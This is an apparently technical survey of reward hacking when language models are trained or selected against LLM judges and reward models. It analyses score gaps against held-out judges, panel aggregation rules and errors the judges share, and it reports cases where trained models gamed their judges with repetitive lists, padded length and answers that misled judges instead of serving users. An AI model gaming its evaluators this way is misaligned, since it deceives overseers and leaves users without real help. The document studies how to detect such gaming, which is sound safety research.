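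On the medical questions, both judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter model rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On the scientific questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't make one curve rise while the other falls. If GPT-4o-mini always gave 30 points too many, its curve would be 30 points too high at every step but would still rise and fall at the same times. They therefore interpret only changes in the gap between the curves, not its size.

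The argument rules out a constant bias, but several other explanations for the widening gap between the scores remain. The gap would also widen if the two judges were unbiased but imperfectly correlated, as it did between the reward models in the best-of-n results, or if they agreed perfectly but used scales with different spreads. In both cases, however, both scores would rise, only at different rates. The decline in Claude's score is therefore much better evidence of exploitation than the widening gap.

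A bias that changes during training could still cause such a decline, for instance if Claude dislikes a style that the language model gradually adopts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out with their test, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and lists of placeholders, and every answer to the scientific questions reached the length limit. Most readers would probably consider these flaws more than a matter of taste. Training against GPT-4o-mini also eventually led to a decline in Mahmoud and colleagues' HealthBench test, which used a different held-out judge.

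The curves alone don't show which judge was right, but Claude is the stronger model and the answers were poor, both of which favour Claude. GPT-4o-mini was also very generous. After 600 steps on the medical task, it credited answers on 41.5% of all criteria where Claude did not, while the reverse happened on only 2.5%. Some of that imbalance may have existed before training, since the judges' scores already differed by 29 points at the start.

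The paper is named for its remedy, which leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. When Yang and colleagues left out about half of the criteria, the average score Claude gave between steps 400 and 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the scientific ones. The judges' scores still differed by 38 points on the medical questions and 30 on the scientific ones. The medical improvement could be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues repeated the medical training of a 4-billion-parameter model with half of the criteria left out, Claude's average was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% with the full rubrics.

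### Conclusions A, B and C

The best support for conclusion A, that the optimized evaluator scores the chosen output higher on average, comes from the best-of-n results of Eisenstein and colleagues, because each reward model was used in turn to choose outputs. In the three experiments from 2026, the researchers never trained a language model against the held-out judge, so differences in leniency and quality could have contributed to the gaps. A better test would train one language model against each of two judges with equal measured accuracy, then have both judges score both models. Adding the two gaps would cancel any constant difference in leniency. If one judge were simply worse, most of the gap should appear in the model trained against that judge, whereas idiosyncrasies of similar size should produce similar gaps for both models.

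The best-of-n results also closely fit conclusion B, that the gap grows with optimization strength, since the gap grew in proportion to the chooser's improvement. The growing divergence between Bai and colleagues' two reward models is consistent with it too. The results with weak training judges go further than conclusion B, because when the held-out score falls, the gap is growing faster than a fixed correlation would imply. The likely reason is that training has found answers the weak judge can't assess properly.

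None of these experiments measured the largest gap in the pool, so none tests conclusion C, that the chosen outputs are those on which the evaluators disagree most. Under the normal model, with the 3-billion-parameter reward models' correlation of 0.76, the gap for the chosen summary should be about 35% of the largest gap. The observed gap with sixty-four summaries was 0.53, so the largest would be about 1.5. The model gives more support to the weaker claim that evaluators disagree more about chosen outputs than about ordinary ones. It puts the typical absolute difference between two reward models' scores at 0.55 standard deviations for an ordinary summary and 0.71 for the best of sixty-four.

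## Panels of evaluators and the errors they share

So far, a single evaluator has made each choice. When several evaluators choose together, their idiosyncrasies partly cancel, and an outside evaluator should agree more closely with the result. Errors that all the evaluators share do not cancel, so a panel and an outside evaluator can give nearly the same high score to a bad output.

### Choosing by the average of four

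In the normal model with a correlation of 0.8, each evaluator's score has a shared component with a variance of 0.8 and an idiosyncratic component with a variance of 0.2. Averaging the scores of J evaluators leaves the shared component whole but shrinks the rest:

variance of the average = 0.8 + 0.2/J

For four evaluators, the panel's average score has a variance of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.92. The best of a hundred candidates is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the panel's expected score for its choice is 2.51 × 0.92, or 2.31. An outside evaluator shares only the common component with the panel, and on average gives the same output a score of 2.51 × 0.8/0.92, or 2.18.

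| Evaluators choosing | Panel's average score | Outside evaluator's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 2.11 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 2.31 | 2.18 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 2.27 | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Unlimited | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0 |

(The gaps come from unrounded scores.) Going from one evaluator to four removes nearly three quarters of the gap, but slightly more than half of that reduction comes from the panel's own score falling by 0.20, while the outside evaluator's score rises by only 0.17. The smaller gap makes the panel look like a bigger improvement than it is. A single evaluator could reach the same outside score of 2.18 by choosing from about 185 candidates instead of a hundred, although the gap would be 0.54.

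The last row gives the average shared component of the best candidate in the pool, which is the upper limit for any panel's choice. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves the corresponding limit for any selection rule when quality is normally distributed.

The panel's members also do fairly well by their own scores. Each gives the panel's choice 2.31 on average. That is less than the 2.51 they would give their own favourite, but more than the 2.13 they could expect if the four drew lots and the winner chose alone.

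### The mean, the minimum and the penalty

A panel can choose the output whose lowest score is highest, rather than the one with the highest mean score. This rule gives every evaluator something close to a veto. The panel can also subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean, usually a multiple of the variance or standard deviation of the members' scores.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who reweights the scores to make an output look as bad as possible, but who pays a price for moving away from equal weights. For K evaluators with scores r₁ to r_K, the result is

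adjusted score = −β log [(e^(−r₁/β) + … + e^(−r_K/β)) / K]

The number β sets how heavily the adversary is penalized for changing the weights. When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing them, and the formula gives the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. In between, the formula gives roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, or exactly that if the uncertainty about the score is normally distributed. Choosing by the mean therefore amounts to assuming that the uncertainty doesn't matter, and choosing by the minimum amounts to assuming that the evaluators could be wrong by almost any amount.

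Here are three invented outputs with scores from four evaluators, using β = 1:

| Output | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 10, 10, 10, 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 7, 7, 7, 11 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7.3 |

The penalty ranks output 1 first, even though no evaluator prefers it to output 3 and one scores output 3 much higher. The extra four points may reflect a quirk of that evaluator, but that score may also be the only accurate one in the row. If the outputs are proofs, perhaps only one evaluator noticed that an odd-looking argument works. A penalty on variance treats an unusually high score the same as an unusually low one, so it rejects outputs that one evaluator rightly favours along with those that one evaluator overrates.

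The penalty also gives output 2 a score of 0, which is lower than any evaluator gave it. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the scores could justify this. Their full formula avoids both problems, because raising one evaluator's score never lowers the adjusted score. They still recommend the simpler penalty as a default for small panels. With five members, however, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

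*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that ten reward models, trained in the same way on top of one language model, scored the same answers differently. The paper interprets these differences as meaningful variation in what the models had learned to prefer. If so, penalizing disagreement suppresses preferences as well as mistakes.

The minimum has a different weakness, because one mistaken evaluator is enough to reject a good output. If each of four evaluators wrongly rejects a good output 10% of the time, independently, at least one of them does so 34% of the time. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) reduces this risk by applying an extra penalty only when both of its judges reject a summary. With the same independent error rate, both judges wrongly reject a good summary only 1% of the time. A single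 rejection still lowers the average. A veto makes more sense when the evaluators have equal standing, as the doctor and the patient do, since each may be entitled to block a leaflet that fails them.

In the normal model, the mean is the best of these rules. Once we know the mean of the four scores, their spread adds no information about the shared component, so penalizing the spread only adds noise. With four evaluators and a hundred candidates, the outside score is 2.18 if the panel chooses by the mean, about 2.14 if it subtracts one standard deviation, and about 2.12 if it uses the minimum. Four evaluators choosing by the minimum do barely better than two choosing by the mean.

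Penalizing disagreement can help when evaluators make larger errors on some outputs than on others. Wide disagreement then suggests that an output's scores are unreliable, so a high score should be shrunk more. Heavy-tailed errors also weaken the case for using the mean. If one of four evaluators overrates an output by eight standard deviations, the mean rises by two, which may be enough for the output to be selected. The minimum rises only if that evaluator would otherwise have given the lowest score.

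### Five reward models choosing together

Eisenstein and colleagues tested these rules in 2023, using panels of five of their reward models. In some panels all five had the same pretraining, and in others each had a different one. The panels chose the best of 64 summaries or the best of 32 answers by an assistant, and a larger reward model scored the choices. These are its average scores when the panels consisted of 3-billion-parameter models:

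| Chosen by | Summaries | Assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Mean minus standard deviation, different pretraining | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Minimum, different pretraining | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The normal model predicts most of this pattern. With 64 summaries, the best-of-n scores implied a correlation of 0.89 between reward models with the same pretraining and 0.76 between those with different pretraining. Given these correlations, the normal model predicts that a panel with different pretrainings will improve on a single reward model about 2.3 times as much as a panel with one pretraining does. The observed ratio was 2.2. For the assistant's answers, the predicted ratio is 1.8 and the observed ratio was 1.7. These predictions don't depend on how closely the larger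 reward model agrees with the smaller ones, provided it agrees with all of them equally.

The mean was also the best rule in both columns, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that the minimum would keep about two thirds of the mean's improvement over a single reward model, but it kept 61% on summaries and only 39% on the assistant's answers. Hahami and colleagues attribute such results to the minimum discarding every score except the lowest. When the smallest reward models judged summaries, however, the minimum and the penalty did slightly better than the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem in that case.

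Panels also helped in reinforcement learning, but they didn't prevent exploitation. With the smallest reward models and the weakest KL penalty, the larger model's score of the summaries ended at −1.78 after training against one reward model, −1.31 with the mean of five that shared a pretraining run, and −0.82 with the mean of five that didn't. Under a stronger KL penalty, that last panel produced a score of −0.34, so training harder against it by weakening the penalty still made the summaries worse.

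Eisenstein and colleagues found the reason in the trained models' answers. About 8% of the answers in the assistant's preference data were lists, and the share was nearly the same among preferred and rejected answers. After training against the panel, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and mentioned fewer numbers. Training against the individual members produced similar changes, so there was no disagreement between members for a panel to use. Eisenstein and colleagues think that reward models can disagree usefully about borderline answers and still make the same mistake about answers far from their training data.

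### Errors that cancel and errors that survive

Afrin and Shihab express this limit in two short formulas. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a common error with variance C and an independent error of its own with variance U. For a panel of J judges,

error variance of the panel's mean = C + U/J

average disagreement = U × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores around their mean. The common error appears only in the first formula. A judge's own error appears in both, but its contribution to the first shrinks as the panel grows.

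A developer who chooses the panel with less disagreement can more than triple the error variance of the mean. In one panel of four evaluators, C is 0 and U is 1, so the disagreement is 0.75 and the error variance of the mean is 0.25. In another panel of four, C is 0.8 and U is 0.2, so the disagreement is 0.15 but the error variance is 0.85.

*OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a system that ranks lists of items and subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean score of several reward models. The paper notes that this doesn't correct bias shared by all the models. It also says that its comparison with a single reward model doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

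Afrin and Shihab then tested five real judges in all 31 possible panels, from single judges to the full five. Each panel chose among up to 32 answers to school mathematics problems, written by a language model so small that only 3% of its answers were correct. They determined true quality by an exact check of the final answer.

On 120 test problems with 32 candidates each, averaging the scores of the panel of five overstated the quality of the chosen answer by 0.107 less than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). The panel also chose a correct answer more often, but only by 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 5.8).

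The choice of rule made hardly any difference. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct answer on 12 of the 120 problems. The minimum, the disagreement penalty and a weighting based on the judges' error correlations each gave 13 correct answers, and the judge that had looked best beforehand gave 9. None of these differences from the mean was statistically clear. A perfect selector would have found a correct answer on 44 problems. These results give no support to the more elaborate rules, but one task with so few correct answers can't show that the rules are equivalent.

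An earlier audit by Afrin and Shihab, which used different problems and scales, found a similar pattern. Its four judges, from three model families, were equivalent to only about one and a half independent judges. With one generator, moving from a single judge to all four reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80, but the shortfall from the best available answer fell only from 1.80 to 1.62. The audit used just one panel of four, so some of the change could be due to which judges were on it.

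### Ignoring disputed outputs

Recent evidence from training is more favourable to rules that use disagreement. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on medical rubrics with two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, instead of one. A third judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models on HealthBench.

Training against DeepSeek alone gave a score of 33.8%, and training against Gemini alone gave 29.6%. Training against the plain average of the two judges gave 30.7%, which was worse than using DeepSeek alone. The researchers then set aside the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, and the score rose to 34.7%.

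This method gives each disputed answer the average reward of the other answers to the same question, rather than a penalty, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. This meets much of the objection to a penalty, which would discourage even an answer that one judge rightly favours. The method may also work better in training than in best-of-n, since training can do without a few answers, while best-of-n requires a decision about each candidate.

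The improvement over the better single judge was less than one percentage point, and the researchers reported the best of several disagreement thresholds they tried. The result is therefore weak evidence that two judges beat one good judge. It is better evidence that a plain average can lose useful information from the judges, because the same pair did four points better once training ignored the cases where they disagreed most. A version that also weighted the judges by their confidence reached 36.4%, but it required a different pair that included GPT-4o-mini, the model that scored the final answers, so the scoring judge was no longer held out.

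### Nine judges and about two votes

All these rules depend on the judges making different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far the mistakes differed among nine language models from seven families, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta models. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

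The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = J / (1 + (J − 1) × average error correlation)

The result is 2.18 for nine judges and already about 1.96 for five. Under this formula, even an unlimited number of judges would give only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair on average. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%.

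Across four datasets, the best stable voting rule recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when it could use the correct answers to set its weights. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because in each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different model families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated and reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94.

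Even on the sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes. The low number therefore doesn't seem to come from ambiguous pairs, where people also disagree and the most common human answer is a doubtful standard. Kohli also simulated independent judges with some items harder than others, and the differences in difficulty explained little of the lost accuracy.

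### Outputs that please every judge

Nobody had optimized Kohli's sentence pairs to fool the judges. Shared errors are more dangerous in a search, because it selects whatever the panel scores highly. If one candidate in a hundred is a bad output that every judge greatly overrates, a pool of a hundred has a 63% chance of containing at least one such output.

Even in the normal model, a panel reduces the gap between evaluators much more than it reduces overrating. Suppose quality accounts for 0.6 of the variance in each evaluator's scores, a common error for 0.2 and an idiosyncratic error for 0.2. The correlation between evaluators is still 0.8, so the gaps are the same as before. When choosing from a hundred candidates, a lone evaluator overrates its choice by 1.00 on average, a panel of four by 0.68 and an unlimited panel by 0.56. Going from one evaluator to four therefore cuts the gap to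 an outside evaluator by 73% but the overrating by only 32%. An unlimited panel eliminates the gap but leaves more than half of the overrating.

The argument's prediction fails in a worse way if the common error has a heavier tail than the other components. A long search still shrinks the gap toward zero, as in the earlier case of a heavy-tailed shared component, but here the outputs that every evaluator scores highly get those scores mostly because of the common error.

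*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes a similar case. A fairly small language model was trained against a single judge that reasons before scoring. It also scored highly with a much larger judge that had no part in choosing its outputs. On a separate creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1, its answers beat a stronger model's about 90% of the time. The researchers read the answers and found that they misled the judges instead of doing what users had asked. A developer who looked only at the scores would have seen several judges agree and concluded that training had gone very well.

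The smaller judge had learned from examples supplied by the larger one, so their shared weaknesses are unsurprising. GPT-4.1 had no such connection to the training judge. It was used in a later test with different questions, and it compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. Its verdicts are therefore the more worrying part of the result. But the effect was uneven, since the trained model won only 39% of the time on a set of difficult prompts, and two other language models trained against such judges did less well on the outside test.

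In companion experiments where the training judges gave scores without reasoning first, the larger judge's score eventually fell while the training judge's score rose, as in the single-judge experiments with weak judges. The cross-evaluator gap was a clear warning sign in those runs, but there was almost no such sign in the runs where the judges shared a weakness.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) found a similar contrast in *Checking the Checkers*, their review of 58 studies of faulty automatic checks in language-model training. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a check is wrong than on whether the model can learn to exploit the error. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, while a rare mistake that the model can trigger at will may come to dominate its outputs. Kohli's figure of 51 in 1,000 therefore can't be used to forecast how often nine judges would all be wrong about optimized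 outputs, where the rate could be far higher.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

On ordinary items, disagreement is a useful but crude signal. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 sentence pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Setting the disputed pairs aside would have removed 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but also 430 correct verdicts. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, outputs on which automatic checks disagreed were mostly incorrect. How suspicious we should be of a disputed item therefore depends on the task and on which judges disagree.

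When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 29 pairs, or 9.1% of the unanimous pairs. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous pairs. All nine were also wrong on another 22 pairs, for a total of 51, but on those they split between the two incorrect answers.

Optimized outputs need to be compared with ordinary ones, as the molecules were, because selection alone produces some disagreement between the panel and an outside evaluator. If the outside evaluator scores them clearly lower on average than ordinary outputs with the same panel scores, selection can't explain the shortfall. Either the search has found outputs that the panel overrates, or the outside evaluator penalizes something that the search has made common. Reading a few dozen of the outputs will often show which explanation is right.

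A shortfall of zero is much harder to interpret. The outputs could be good, or they could exploit an error that the panel shares with the outside evaluator, and these cases can't be told apart from the scores alone. More judges with the same weaknesses would also agree, which would make the average look more precise without making it more accurate.

Low disagreement within the panel is even weaker evidence if the panel chose the output by its minimum score or with a penalty for disagreement. Those rules favour outputs on which the members agree, so their agreement is partly a result of the search. Choosing by the mean doesn't have this effect in the normal model, but the members still give the chosen output higher scores than an outside evaluator would. Only an evaluator that took no part in the choice can provide an independent check.

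High disagreement on optimized outputs is therefore informative, but low disagreement is reassuring only if separate evidence shows that the evaluators make different mistakes. Human readers may help supply that evidence. Kohli estimated that ten people labelling the same items provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine language models. That estimate treats the people as interchangeable, and people can also share errors, especially about long or technical answers. Exact checks, where they exist, as for the school mathematics problems, can reveal mistakes that every judge makes.
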